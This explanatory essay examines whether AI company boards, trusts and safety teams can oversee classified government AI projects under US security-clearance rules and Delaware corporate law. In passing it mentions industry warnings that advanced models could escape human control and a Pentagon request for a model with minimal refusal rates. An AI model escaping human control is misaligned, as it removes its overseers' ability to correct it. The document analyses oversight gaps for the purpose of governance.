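# Can Boards and Safety Teams Oversee Secret Government Projects at AI Companies?

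## What compartmented work is and who inside an AI company would oversee it

The United States government restricts who may see information whose release could harm national security, and companies that handle such information for the government must apply the same restrictions. Compartmented work is the most tightly held part of this system. Officials must approve each person individually for a particular project before that person may learn about it. Companies that build aircraft, satellites and submarines have done such work for decades, but the developers of large AI models are new to secret work of any kind. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes. Those prototypes became the basis of the AI tools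 now running on the military's classified networks.

Some AI companies have board committees, trustees, a nonprofit parent or teams of safety researchers whose job is to keep the company's technology safe. Membership alone gives no one the right to see classified work. The question is whether members can still oversee work that the law may forbid them to see.

### How the layers of secrecy fit together

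*Executive Order 13526* (2009), issued by the Obama administration, sets the basic rules for classification. It defines three levels by the harm a leak could reasonably cause to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The government can classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it, and only on certain subjects. AI work easily fits two national security subjects on that list, which are scientific and technological matters and the capabilities or vulnerabilities of systems. So research that an AI company does for its own purposes generally can't be classified, but a report it writes for an agency about the same model may be.

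A security clearance is a finding that a person is eligible to see information up to a given level. The company needs a similar finding about itself, called a facility clearance. Before seeing any classified information, a cleared person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know that information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acronyms and Definitions*, part of the security rules for contractors, someone who already holds the information must decide that the recipient requires it for tasks "essential to the fulfillment of a classified contract or program". An engineer who installs a model on a secret network plainly meets this test, but a director who wants to judge whether the installation was wise has a harder case to make, because the contract could probably go ahead without the director's opinion.

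Two other systems add controls to the three levels. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is classified intelligence about sources, methods or analysis, and the Director of National Intelligence sets up the formal systems that control access to it. A special access program (SAP) can protect a wider range of things, such as a weapon, a technology or an operation. Neither is a level above Top Secret, although people often speak as if it were, and some SAPs require only a Secret clearance. SAPs add protection through tighter controls and a short list of approved people.

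Under the 2009 order, only a few senior officials may create a SAP. They must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules cannot protect it, unless a statute requires the program. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) sets out how a person gains access. Somebody already in the same program must nominate the candidate, so an overseer cannot simply apply from outside. The candidate must also hold the right clearance, have an acceptable background investigation or be under continuous vetting, be willing to take random polygraph examinations, and sign an agreement for the program. An official with authority over access then decides. Company representatives get access to the information their contract covers.

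The Department of Defense's companion document, *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), recognizes oversight as a reason to grant access. It limits access to the minimum number of people necessary and requires that each of them "contribute to program execution or oversight". But the directive is mostly about oversight by government officials, and a candidate must still show a need to know. Only a generous reading of the word "oversight" would give a company's directors or trustees a right to access.

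SAPs also differ in how much outsiders may know about them. The government admits that an acknowledged program exists but keeps its details secret. When a program is unacknowledged, even its existence is secret from anyone without authorization. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gives Timber Wind, a nuclear rocket project, as a past example. A waived program is an unacknowledged one that the Secretary of Defense has also exempted from the standard reporting to Congress. Every classified contract comes with a form that specifies its security requirements. For a new acknowledged program, that form is normally unclassified, though controlled, unless the contractor's relationship with the government is itself concealed. For an unacknowledged program, the form can be classified too, so an uncleared executive who went through the company's contracts might find no trace of the work.

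A security clearance and a seat on a committee that oversees the Pentagon do not give a member of Congress access to every Pentagon SAP. After passing the standard checks, a defense committee member may see all SAPs within the committee's jurisdiction, including unacknowledged ones, unless the reporting rules have been waived. The Department of Defense groups related programs under a top tier called an "umbrella", and approval for an umbrella also covers the compartments and sub-compartments beneath it. Access to a waived program is limited to the committee's chair, its ranking member, the staff directors and one security manager, unless the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense approves somebody else.

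### Four kinds of secret AI work

The best documented kind of secret work at an AI company is running a standard model on a classified network. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the military's classified work on Anthropic's models had moved to other companies' models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael also compared how users of Maven, a military data system from the company Palantir, liked ChatGPT and Grok. The customer, the models and the existence of the arrangement are thus public, but what officers and analysts ask, what the model answers, and what they then do stay secret. AI companies learn about misuse and malfunction partly from records of how people use their models, so safety staff lose a real source of information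 when those records are classified and they lack the clearance and need-to-know to read them.

When a company builds or adapts a model for an agency, the model itself can also be secret. Documents obtained through a lawsuit show that the Pentagon sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI (Biddle 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is one of the main safeguards in public products, so safety test results for the public version do not carry over to a version that seldom refuses. Adaptation need not be secret. Vincent describes government-tuned models on GenAI.mil, the military's unclassified AI platform. But an agency has reason to classify a custom model's behavior if that behavior would reveal how the agency plans to use it, even if the agency is publicly known to be the customer.

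When the government tests a company's model against classified material, the secret belongs to the government. President Trump signed an order on AI and security, *Executive Order 14409* (2026, Federal Register), in June 2026. According to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026), it directs the National Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of commercial models and invites developers to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before wider release. The model, the agency and the existence of testing are public, but the test itself is secret. An agency might tell a safety team that its model did alarmingly well at a task without saying what the task was. Secrecy also extends beyond the test questions. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August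 2026 but had not published it by September 10, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later refused to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Research inside a compartment can hide the customer, the use, the model and even the project's existence. A small group of approved employees might train a model or develop a technique for a program that their colleagues have never heard of. A lack of public evidence for such projects at AI companies means little, since an unacknowledged program is supposed to leave none. There is some reason to expect them, because the Department of Defense makes its under secretary for research and engineering responsible for identifying cutting-edge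 technology development that requires SAP protection. Michael, who holds that post, also speaks for the Pentagon's use of commercial AI models, so he is well placed to see which AI work might be given that protection.

### The people who would do the overseeing

The board of directors is ultimately responsible for a company's business, including secret work. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety and security decisions. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board. OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business and has a charitable mission. Safety teams are the employees who test models, set safeguards, and advise on or decide whether a model can be deployed.

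Overseers' powers differ a good deal between companies, but the security rules alone make access easiest to justify for the people with the least power to act on what they see. This is because need-to-know depends on having a task on the contract. A safety researcher who tests the custom model has such a task, but usually has little authority over whether the company keeps the contract. Trustees and a nonprofit parent can change who runs the company, but they have hardly any tasks on any particular contract.

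### What secrecy protects, and what the companies promised

The reasons for keeping people out are serious. The Congressional Research Service, in *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, describes the aim as making it less likely that people or foreign nations will get government information and use it to harm the country. Each additional person who knows a secret is another person a foreign intelligence service can bribe, deceive or hack. This is a particular concern in AI work. If a classified test shows that a model can break into a certain kind of military system, a candid report to a dozen directors would also be useful to an attacker who obtained it.

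The government does supervise secret work. The Department of Defense assigns every SAP to an official who oversees it. Its general counsel reviews the plans that lead to new programs, and other offices examine budgets and costs. Military commands need a written legal review of a secret capability, including a weapons review, before they can plan to use it. The 2009 order also forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. But these checks serve the government's purposes, and an official can find a program lawful, affordable and useful without asking whether the contractor has kept its own safety commitments. The order's procedure for challenging improper classification is open only to authorized holders of the information, so a director who has never seen a document cannot use the procedure to challenge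 its classification.

The companies set up internal checks because they thought their products unusually dangerous. Their leaders have warned for years that advanced models could help people make weapons, attack computer networks, or escape human control, and they presented special boards, trusts and safety teams as part of the answer. Those dangers remain when the customer is a government. Some may grow, because a model on a classified network may do more hazardous work with fewer refusals, and the outside researchers who find faults in public models cannot examine it there. A company that exempted all classified work from its internal checks would exempt some of the cases they were meant to cover.

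### What oversight requires

To oversee a project, a person or body must know that it exists, get enough information about it, have the skill to judge that information, and be able to stop or change the project. Secrecy affects each of these requirements differently.

Knowing that a project exists is the easiest requirement to meet. A board can know that its company runs a model for the Pentagon without seeing any classified material. Only unacknowledged programs and unusual arrangements, such as a contract under cover, prevent this. When they do, the other requirements hardly matter, because the board won't know there is a project to ask about.

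The amount of information needed depends on the decision. To approve a general policy on military work, directors may need only the type of customer and the type of use. To decide whether a custom model is safe, somebody needs test results. Summaries help, but under the Obama administration's order, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that the separate facts do not. A quarterly briefing that listed every agency, model and purpose on one page could therefore become classified, even if each line were unclassified on its own.

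A company may have to choose between an overseer who is allowed to see a project and one who has the skill to understand it. A retired general on the board may hold a clearance but know little about how AI models fail. A researcher who knows a great deal about that may be a foreign citizen, and AI companies employ many. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, non-citizens can be given only limited access, and only to Confidential and Secret information. A Pentagon SAP generally also requires an agreement with the person's own government.

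The power to stop or change a project can exist without any of the rest. A board that has seen nothing of the classified work can vote to refuse all classified contracts, or only those for which it cannot get a safety report from someone cleared to write one. This control is blunt because the board cannot tell a reckless project from a careful one, but voting this way requires no clearance. A cleared safety researcher, by contrast, may know exactly what is wrong with a model but be unable to lawfully discuss it with anyone above them in the company.

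## What the security rules say about directors, trustees and parent bodies

The federal security rules for contractors determine whether anyone senior can lawfully hear a cleared researcher's worries. eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) is the online text of these rules, which form Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Their purpose is to protect classified information held by contractors, so they are concerned with the harm a director or owner could do to secrets or classified contracts, regardless of whether that person's role is to keep a dangerous product safe.

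### How a company gets a facility clearance

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (section 117.9 of the rules) requires a government contracting office or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it. They can sponsor the company as early as the bidding stage if it needs classified information to take part. The company must exist under American law, have its premises in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. It must not be under so much foreign influence that a clearance would conflict with the national interest.

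The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency handles these applications for Pentagon work and later inspects the companies. Its 2024 briefing for applicants, *The Facility Clearance Process*, lists the documents it requires, including bylaws, proof of ownership, an organization chart and a certificate about foreign interests. Analysts use the governing documents to find out who has control of the company, "whether exercised or not". At the time, the agency received nearly 2,300 sponsorship requests a year and rejected half of them, and it rejected an average of over 70% of document packages. An AI company with a trust or a nonprofit above it would submit unusual documents to a process that many ordinary companies fail at the first attempt.

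A company can get a facility clearance only if its own employees need access to classified information at the level requested, according to the Defense Security Service's *FCL Orientation Handbook* (2018), which the inspecting agency issued under its former name. If a cleared cloud provider runs an AI developer's standard model on a secret network and the developer's staff never see the data, the developer may have no grounds for a facility clearance, and so no way to get its directors cleared for that work. This is a fairly direct inference from the rules.

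### The officials who must hold clearances

Part 117 requires every cleared company to have three cleared officials. The senior management official has ultimate authority over the facility, the facility security officer runs its protective measures, and a third official runs a program to detect insiders who might leak or do harm. One employee can hold more than one of these posts. The senior management official, typically the chief executive, must stay fully informed about the facility's classified operations and cannot pass accountability for them to a subordinate. Part 117 has no closer equivalent to a board's duty of oversight, and it assigns this one to a manager.

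The chair of a corporation's board, though not among the three, needs a clearance at the same level as the company's under the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5220.32 Volume 1* (2018), which instructs the department's own officials. If the bylaws rotate the chair among the directors, everyone who could take the post needs one too. If a board has no chair, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency requires clearances for a majority of the directors. A cleared corporation should therefore have at least one cleared director, and often two, since the chief executive usually sits on the board.

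When a company appoints a new chair or chief executive who lacks a clearance, section 117.9 lets the board temporarily exclude that person from classified information while the government decides whether to grant one, as long as a cleared employee can carry out the person's security duties. During that time, the company's most senior person may be unable to see any of its classified work.

### Everyone else with influence

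The company must also list its other key management personnel. These include officials who hold a majority interest or stock in the company, and officials with "direct or indirect authority to influence or decide issues" affecting its management, operations or classified contracts. Ordinary directors clearly belong on the list. Read literally, the definition also covers a head of safety who can hold back a model that a classified contract depends on. But the government has to agree to the list and might read the definition more narrowly.

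For each of these people, the government can either require a clearance as a condition of the facility clearance or let the company formally exclude the person from classified information. A company can make its own preliminary assessment, but according to the Defense Security Service, the government's representative makes the final decision after analyzing the corporation as a whole.

Part 117 guarantees the people on the list only one report, a briefing on the company's inspection of its own security program. Every year the senior management official must certify that the other key management personnel have received it. The inspection covers how well the company guards classified information, so a director could read a perfect result and still know nothing about what the company's models do on a secret network.

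### What a board affirms when it excludes someone

To exclude a director, the board passes an exclusion resolution and sends a copy to the government. The wording for the resolution is in a table at section 117.7(c)(2). Section 117.9(f) and the reporting requirements in section 117.8 still cite 117.7(b)(5)(ii), which no longer exists. Paragraph 117.7(b)(5) now covers the manager of classified computer systems.

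The board affirms that the named person will not need or have classified information and can be effectively kept from it. It also affirms that the person "does not occupy a position that would enable them to adversely affect" the company's policies or practices in handling classified contracts. A second version covers only Secret or Top Secret information, so a company can exclude a director from a higher level and still let that director see material below it.

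A member of an AI company's safety committee could easily accept the part about access, but the part about position is harder. If the committee can order the company to withdraw a model that the Pentagon runs on a classified network, it can interrupt a classified contract, which the Pentagon would certainly consider an adverse effect.

One might reply that the rules exist to protect secrets, and that halting a faulty model reveals none and might even improve the company's performance of the contract. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Key personnel* (1997), the parallel rule for companies that hold classified nuclear information (10 CFR 95.18), gives this reading a little support. Its wording is almost the same, but the version for higher-level information refers to practices in the "protection of classified information" rather than the performance of classified work. The drafters may have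 seen no great difference between the two.

The text of Part 117, however, supports the opposite reading. Its provisions on foreign control list two separate dangers: a foreign owner could gain unauthorized access to classified information, or could adversely affect the performance of a classified contract. The second would not need its own listing if harming performance only meant exposing secrets. On the wording alone, a person who can stop a model mid-contract seems to hold the kind of position that the board must deny.

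Officials apply the rules less strictly in practice. Defense companies routinely exclude outside directors, even though any board can dismiss the chief executive or abandon a line of business. If a share in that collective power were enough to prevent exclusion, no company could exclude a director. The Defense Security Service advised that directors other than the chair typically do not hold authority that would prevent exclusion, though this can vary between corporations. Officials thus seem to judge the authority a person holds individually, which is small for a director with one vote among seven or ten.

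This reply works well for an ordinary director who cares about safety, but less well for a chief safety officer with a personal veto or a small committee that can act without the full board. The Pentagon's manual bases some clearance requirements on delegated power in other kinds of organization. If a university's board delegates some of its duties to an executive committee, the committee's chair needs a clearance. If a partnership delegates its management to a committee, every member needs one. An official could apply the same reasoning to a safety committee with binding powers, though the manual doesn't require this for corporations.

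The agency's briefing and handbook do not address vetoes on safety grounds. When a company has a business structure that the manual does not cover, officials must consult the office of the under secretary of defense for intelligence and security before processing it. An AI company with a novel arrangement would therefore probably get an answer specific to its case, which the public might never see.

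An older model resolution shows how much the wording matters. It began by declaring that the chair, the senior management official and the facility security officer held the required clearances or would apply for them. It then named the excluded directors and declared that they would not adversely affect the company's classified contracts. A director with a veto could honestly promise not to misuse it, but could not honestly agree to the current wording, which denies that excluded directors have such power. The current wording also omits the declaration about the chair, although the Pentagon still requires the chair to be cleared. The Defense Security Service's *FCL Orientation Handbook* (2021) still listed a model resolution for directors after Part 117 had appeared, so a company may come across both wordings.

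The wording for temporary exclusions includes no statement about the person's position, which makes sense because a company can use it for a chief executive, who can obviously affect classified contracts. Since the drafters omitted the statement where it would be false, they probably meant it seriously elsewhere.

An AI company can deal with the problem by asking the government to clear the overseer. It can also sign the resolution and rely on the customary reading, but the government could later cite the resolution against an overseer who tries to halt a model. Or it can exclude classified contracts from the overseer's powers, which makes the resolution true but gives up oversight of those contracts.

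### Parent companies, nonprofits and trusts

Part 117 defines a parent as an entity that owns at least a majority of another entity's voting securities, which entitle the holder to vote for directors. Under section 117.9(j), the government processes the parent and the subsidiary separately. If it decides that the parent needs a facility clearance, the parent's clearance must be at least as high as the subsidiary's.

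The parent usually gets no clearance. The Department of Defense manual calls for excluding it from access to classified information unless it has its own government requirement for that access. Once officials decide to exclude the immediate parent, they also process every company above it for exclusion, unless one of them has an independent need. Each parent still has to disclose its governing documents, its ownership, and the names and citizenship of its key people.

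A parent that excludes itself from access also gives up some authority over its subsidiary, and how much depends on the text it signs. Under the manual's wording, the parent delegates full authority to the subsidiary to act independently in matters related to safeguarding classified information. The 2018 handbook's model text for a corporate parent is much broader, making the subsidiary "completely independent" in all matters related to its responsibility to perform on classified contracts. But the same handbook's model text for organizations that own part of a limited liability company limits the independence to safeguarding.

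This difference could decide whether a nonprofit that controls an AI company has any say over the company's secret work. Under the narrow wording, the nonprofit must leave the handling of documents and clearances to the subsidiary, but it can still order the subsidiary to drop a contract it thinks unsafe. If it signs the broad wording, it arguably gives up that power. A nonprofit should therefore insist on the narrow version. It has a good argument for this, because the manual gives instructions to the officials who process the clearance, while the handbook is only guidance for applicants. Whether charity or trust law would let the nonprofit sign the broad version is a separate question.

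It is unclear whether the bodies that control the leading AI companies count as parents. A trust or foundation may choose most of a company's directors through a special class of shares while holding few of its ordinary votes, so whether it owns a majority of the voting securities depends on how one counts them.

Such a body would probably come to the government's attention anyway. The list of key management personnel includes officials with indirect authority over the company, and under the handbook, shareholders with significant control may need clearances. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board, which seems like significant control. It wouldn't matter that the trustees had never opposed management, because the agency looks for control whether or not anyone has used it. This is inference, but a company would be unwise to leave its trust off the organization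 chart.

Once the government had identified the trust, it would have to clear the trust, clear its trustees, or exclude them. A facility clearance for the trust itself seems unlikely, because the trust would need its own reason to see classified information and its own cleared officials. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule and the Pentagon's manual both mention trustees among the people a board may exclude. But Part 117 treats a board of trustees as one kind of governing board, and these passages most naturally refer to trustees who run a university or similar institution. They leave unclear how the rules apply to trustees of a separate trust that chooses another organization's directors. Exclusion is still the most likely result, but it would raise the same difficulty about the trustees' position, because the trust as a whole can replace the people who decide whether to keep a contract,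 even though each trustee has only one vote.

### Who can get a clearance

Part 117 limits an AI company's ability to get its overseers cleared. Contractors may request clearances only for the minimum number of employees and consultants necessary, and may not build up a reserve of cleared staff. They also may not request a clearance for anyone who is not their employee or consultant.

These limits do not affect a chair whom the government has required to hold a clearance. An outside director who only wants to be better informed is in a weaker position, because the company must determine that access is essential to tasks under a classified contract. A trustee of a separate trust is in a still weaker position, because the company would apparently have to engage the trustee as a consultant unless the government treats the trustee as one of the company's key management personnel and requires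 a clearance. Part 117 defines a consultant as someone under contract who is directly compensated for professional or technical assistance. Anthropic's trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, so paying them as consultants in order to inform them would be awkward.

These restrictions constrain the company much more than the government, and only the government can get around them. Under section 117.2, Part 117 does not limit federal agencies' authority to grant access to any individual they designate. An agency that wanted a trustee or an outside safety expert to see a classified test could therefore arrange it under other rules.

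Citizenship is a firmer barrier. Only American citizens are eligible for a clearance, which rules out even permanent residents who have worked at a company for years. Foreign citizens can be given limited access, but this is meant for rare cases. The person must have unique or unusual skills that a specific contract urgently needs, there must be no cleared or clearable citizen readily available, and a senior official at the contracting agency must approve. Even then, the person cannot see intelligence information or anything the government has not approved for release to their country.

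The rules could greatly affect safety teams because contractors must make every effort to keep non-citizens out of duties that may require classified access. A company would probably split its safety team, with citizens testing the classified version of a model and everyone else working on the public one. Foreign colleagues could still design tests for the cleared group to run, but they might never learn the results, which would make it hard for them to improve the tests. A large company would also struggle to show that no suitable citizen was available, even if the best person for a particular test was a foreigner.

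Exclusion is a harder problem for foreign directors than for American ones. Under the manual, the board must exclude a foreign director from all classified information, and the director must not be in a position to adversely affect classified contracts. An American safety overseer who failed that test could apply for a clearance instead, but a foreign one could not. If officials read the test strictly, the company would have to take away the foreign director's power to halt classified work or remove the director from the board.

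### Access to special access programs and intelligence compartments

A clearance only makes a director eligible to receive classified information. Part 117 leaves decisions on access to SAPs and SCI to the government authority responsible for each category, so a company cannot grant access to its own chair. The senior management official's duty to stay fully informed does not seem to override that authority. A chief executive cannot have access to a program without the approval of the officials in charge of it.

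Under Section 117.23, the contract adds the special requirements for such work. A company must accept these security measures before entering negotiations that might lead to participation. A board that wants to attach safety conditions must therefore decide on them before it knows what the program is. For example, it could require that at least one safety team member be approved for any program in which the company adapts a model. If the government refuses, the company can decline to participate.

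Directive 5205.07 and the documents under it provide the details for the Pentagon's SAPs. They cover the nomination and approval of candidates and include a four-volume security manual. Section 117.23 makes these policies binding on a company when its contract includes them.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency ordinarily inspects cleared companies, including those that work on SAPs. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense can remove a SAP contract from the agency's supervision, and such a contract is called a carve-out. According to the Department of Defense, this generally happens when the contract's existence, or its connection with the program, is secret. Another part of the Pentagon then takes over the security inspections, and a central office for SAPs tracks the arrangement. A board that relies on the agency's regular reviews would therefore learn nothing from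 them about a carve-out.

The protection of SCI also has its own supervisor, the contracting agency. All activities involving SCI, including conversations, must take place in specially approved rooms, so even directors with the necessary approvals could not discuss it in their usual boardroom or on a video call from home. The ordinary inspecting agency does not record or verify who has access to SAPs or SCI, so it could not give a board a list of employees who know about a project.

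### The government's power to take a clearance away

The government can revoke an overseer's access. Under Part 117, access must be clearly consistent with national security interests, and the government decides whether it is. *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) concerned a laborer who lost his job at a submarine refit facility after the Navy denied him a clearance. The Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the substance of the denial. It regarded such decisions as predictions about a person's future behavior that the executive branch should make. Since then, courts have mostly been reluctant to second-guess individual clearance decisions.

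In April 2025 President Trump used this power against a company as well as a person. He ordered agencies to revoke any clearance held by Chris Krebs, who had led the government's cybersecurity agency and had rejected Trump's claims that fraud decided the 2020 election. The order also suspended, pending a review, the clearances of people at organizations associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where he was then an executive. SentinelOne said fewer than ten of its employees held clearances. Krebs resigned from the company about a week after the order.

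Some judges have since limited the government's power to suspend or revoke clearances. In May 2025 Judge Beryl Howell struck down an order against the law firm Perkins Coie that had, among other things, suspended its employees' clearances. The government appealed. In December 2025 Judge Amir Ali blocked the use of a presidential memorandum to revoke the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who often represents whistleblowers, but left officials free to act against him through the normal process. Both judges distinguished an individual judgment about trustworthiness, which *Egan* protects, from a sweeping or retaliatory order. These rulings give a targeted overseer some hope but not much practical protection, since Zaid waited about nine months for his ruling and a company can train and deploy a new model in less time.

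If the government suspends or revokes the clearance of someone who must hold one, such as the chair, the Pentagon's manual requires officials to invalidate or revoke the company's facility clearance too. The company can avoid this only by immediately removing the person from the post and excluding them from classified information. While its facility clearance is invalid, the company cannot win new classified contracts, and it can continue existing ones only if the contracting agency agrees.

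The government can therefore influence who chairs the board of an AI company that depends on classified business. Nothing suggests that the drafters intended this, and the manual's procedure makes sense when a chair really is a spy or a serious security risk. But a chair who had just refused to supply a model without its safeguards would have good reason to consider that the government could revoke their clearance. An excluded director does not face this risk because they have no clearance to lose.

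### A board of seven

A hypothetical AI company has seven directors. The chair, the chief executive and one outside director hold Top Secret clearances, and the board has passed a resolution excluding the other four from access to classified information. The company joins an acknowledged Pentagon special access program (SAP) to adapt a model, and the officials in charge approve one of the three cleared directors for access. The table shows how many directors meet each requirement.

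| Gate | Directors who pass | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Seat on the board | 7 | Unclassified facts, such as the existence of the contract and the name of the customer |
| Top Secret clearance | 3 | Nothing more until they have a need to know it |
| Need-to-know for the company's ordinary classified contracts | 0 to 3 | The classified material that each director's task requires |
| Approval for the SAP | 1 | Program information within the terms of the approval |
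| Approval for a separate compartment inside the SAP | 0 or 1 | Whatever officials keep there, perhaps the model's test results |

The seven directors form 21 possible pairs, all of which can discuss the unclassified facts. Three pairs can discuss an ordinary classified contract if all three cleared directors have a need to know about it. No pair can discuss the SAP, because only one director knows anything secret about it. That director may be certain that the model is dangerous but unable to explain why to any other director.

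If officials approve only one director, they will often choose the chief executive, who runs the company and can most easily show a need to know. The board would then depend for its information on the person it is supposed to supervise. If they chose an outside director instead, the board would have an independent view, but that director could not check it with anyone else on the board. If they approved a second director, the two could discuss the project, but only with each other.

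The four excluded directors are a majority of the seven-member board, so they could cancel the contract without the votes of the three who hold clearances. Yet the board has affirmed that the position each of the four holds does not enable them to adversely affect classified contracts. That is defensible for each director individually but plainly untrue of the four together. Even if officials approved all three cleared directors for the SAP, the three could not carry a vote unless the board had delegated the decision to them in advance, as some defense contractors do with a classified-business committee.

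If the program were unacknowledged, the company might not tell six of the directors that it existed. The one director who knew could vote against a related budget or ask for a general policy on custom models, but could not give the real reason. If the government withdrew that director's approval, nobody on the board would know about the work, and only someone already in the program could nominate a replacement.

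## What company, charity and trust law asks of overseers who cannot see

Directors keep all their legal duties even when security rules exclude them from a secret project. State law sets those duties, and Delaware's matters most because many large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are Delaware corporations. Delaware courts developed the duty of oversight in cases about illegal payments, food safety and aircraft safety. They do not appear to have applied it to a classified program, so some of what follows is inference.

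### The duty to oversee

*In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996) concerned a healthcare company that had paid doctors for referring patients, which cost it about $250 million in penalties and repayments. Stockholders sued the directors on the company's behalf (a derivative suit) for failing to notice. The court wrote that directors are liable for poor oversight only if the failure is serious enough to show bad faith. In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard and made it part of the duty of loyalty. A Delaware company can shield its directors from damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

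Directors can break their duty of oversight by never trying to set up a system to inform them about central risks, or by consciously ignoring warnings from such a system. Directors who try to oversee these risks but do it badly are generally not held liable.

Strine's opinion for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows how little one board had done to monitor food safety. The ice cream maker Blue Bell recalled all its products in 2015 after a listeria outbreak killed three people. According to the complaint, the company had received ten positive listeria tests in 2014, but the minutes of that year's board meetings mention none of them. The board had no food safety committee, set aside no regular time to discuss the subject, and did not require managers to report on it. The lower court had dismissed the suit because Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, outside audits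 and government inspections. The Supreme Court reversed, and Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes its explanation that nominal compliance with regulations did not imply that the board had monitored food safety. The same reasoning would apply to an AI company that relied on good results in the government's security inspections.

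The Boeing case shows that a board can have several committees and still miss the central risk. After two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, stockholders sued the directors. Zurn's ruling in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) let them proceed on both grounds, that the board lacked a reporting system and that it ignored warnings. Boeing's board had five standing committees, including one for "Special Programs", but none was responsible for overseeing airplane safety. The audit committee handled general risk and, according to the complaint, never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX before regulators grounded it. The directors later agreed to a $237.5 million settlement, JD Supra reports. An AI company could repeat this mistake by creating a classified-business committee that monitors budgets and security but has no duty to ask how the models behave.

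Neither ruling found that the directors had broken their duties. At that stage, courts assume the stockholders' factual claims are true and decide only whether the case can continue.

It is uncertain whether Delaware courts would treat the safety of AI models in the same way. A company that sells little besides AI models depends on their safety much as Blue Bell depended on safe ice cream. But federal regulators set detailed rules for food and aircraft, while American law has fewer specific safety rules for AI. Courts have been far less willing to hold directors liable for failing to monitor ordinary business risks. In 2009, for example, the Court of Chancery dismissed oversight claims over Citigroup's subprime mortgage losses. Stockholders would therefore have a stronger case if a safety failure also broke a law or a binding commitment.

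### Officers and heads of safety

The duty extends to officers. In *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), Vice Chancellor Travis Laster let stockholders sue the company's former head of human resources for ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information within their area of responsibility, and must deal with warnings or report them upward. They also can't ignore credible evidence of lawbreaking, even if it falls in someone else's area. Liability still requires bad faith. Laster dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors in March 2023 because criticism of their response did not show bad faith, according to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Against Directors* (2023).

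A head of safety who is formally a corporate officer would probably owe this duty for the safety of the company's models. Ordinary safety researchers usually aren't officers. If the head of safety has no access to a classified deployment, a good-faith effort would at least include asking for a deputy with clearance and telling the board that nobody on the safety team can see the deployment. When the contract is public, that warning would rarely reveal anything classified. If the head of safety does have access, secrecy rules may prevent them from reporting upward as the duty requires.

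### When a director's right to information meets federal secrecy

Delaware directors normally have a very broad right to company information, which Laster described as "essentially unfettered" in *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013). Jason Kalisman was a director of a hotel company whose other directors planned a major transaction without him. When he asked for information, they told him that nothing was happening. They then gave him one day's notice of the vote and hundreds of pages of documents. The court held that the company could not withhold its lawyers' earlier advice from one director while sharing it with the rest. Fear that he might misuse the information did not justify withholding it, because the company could sue him if he did.

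Laster recognized three situations that limit a director's access to privileged legal material: the parties agreed beforehand to restrict access, the board openly formed a committee that keeps its own legal advice confidential, or the director and the company became opponents. None quite fits a classified project. An exclusion resolution is a little like a prior agreement, but Laster left open how far directors can give up their rights by agreement.

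Federal secrecy law prevails over the director's right. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and unauthorized disclosure of classified information can be a federal crime. It is therefore settled that a Delaware court could not order a company to show an uncleared director a classified test report. Delaware law also forbids directors from knowingly making their company break the law, so it is hard to see how a duty to inform colleagues could require a leak.

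But federal law overrides the right only where the two conflict. An uncleared director should still be able to demand the unclassified contract terms, the revenue, the number of staff assigned to the work, and the company's policy on modifying models for governments. If managers refused all questions about a publicly known contract because it was "classified", the director could ask a court to order them to hand over the unclassified records. This is an inference, but it follows closely from *Kalisman*.

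### What scholars have found

Law professor Andrew Verstein's *The Corporate Governance of National Security* (2018) is the most detailed study of how these two bodies of law conflict. It uses records requests, archives and interviews to examine about 400 contractors with foreign-ownership agreements. Many of their boards have two classes of director. Outside directors, whom the government approves, hold clearances and see classified information. Inside directors represent the foreign owner and are not allowed to learn anything classified, even when it is crucial to understanding the company's business risks. Verstein notes that company law allows committees but does not normally divide a board into informed and uninformed classes.

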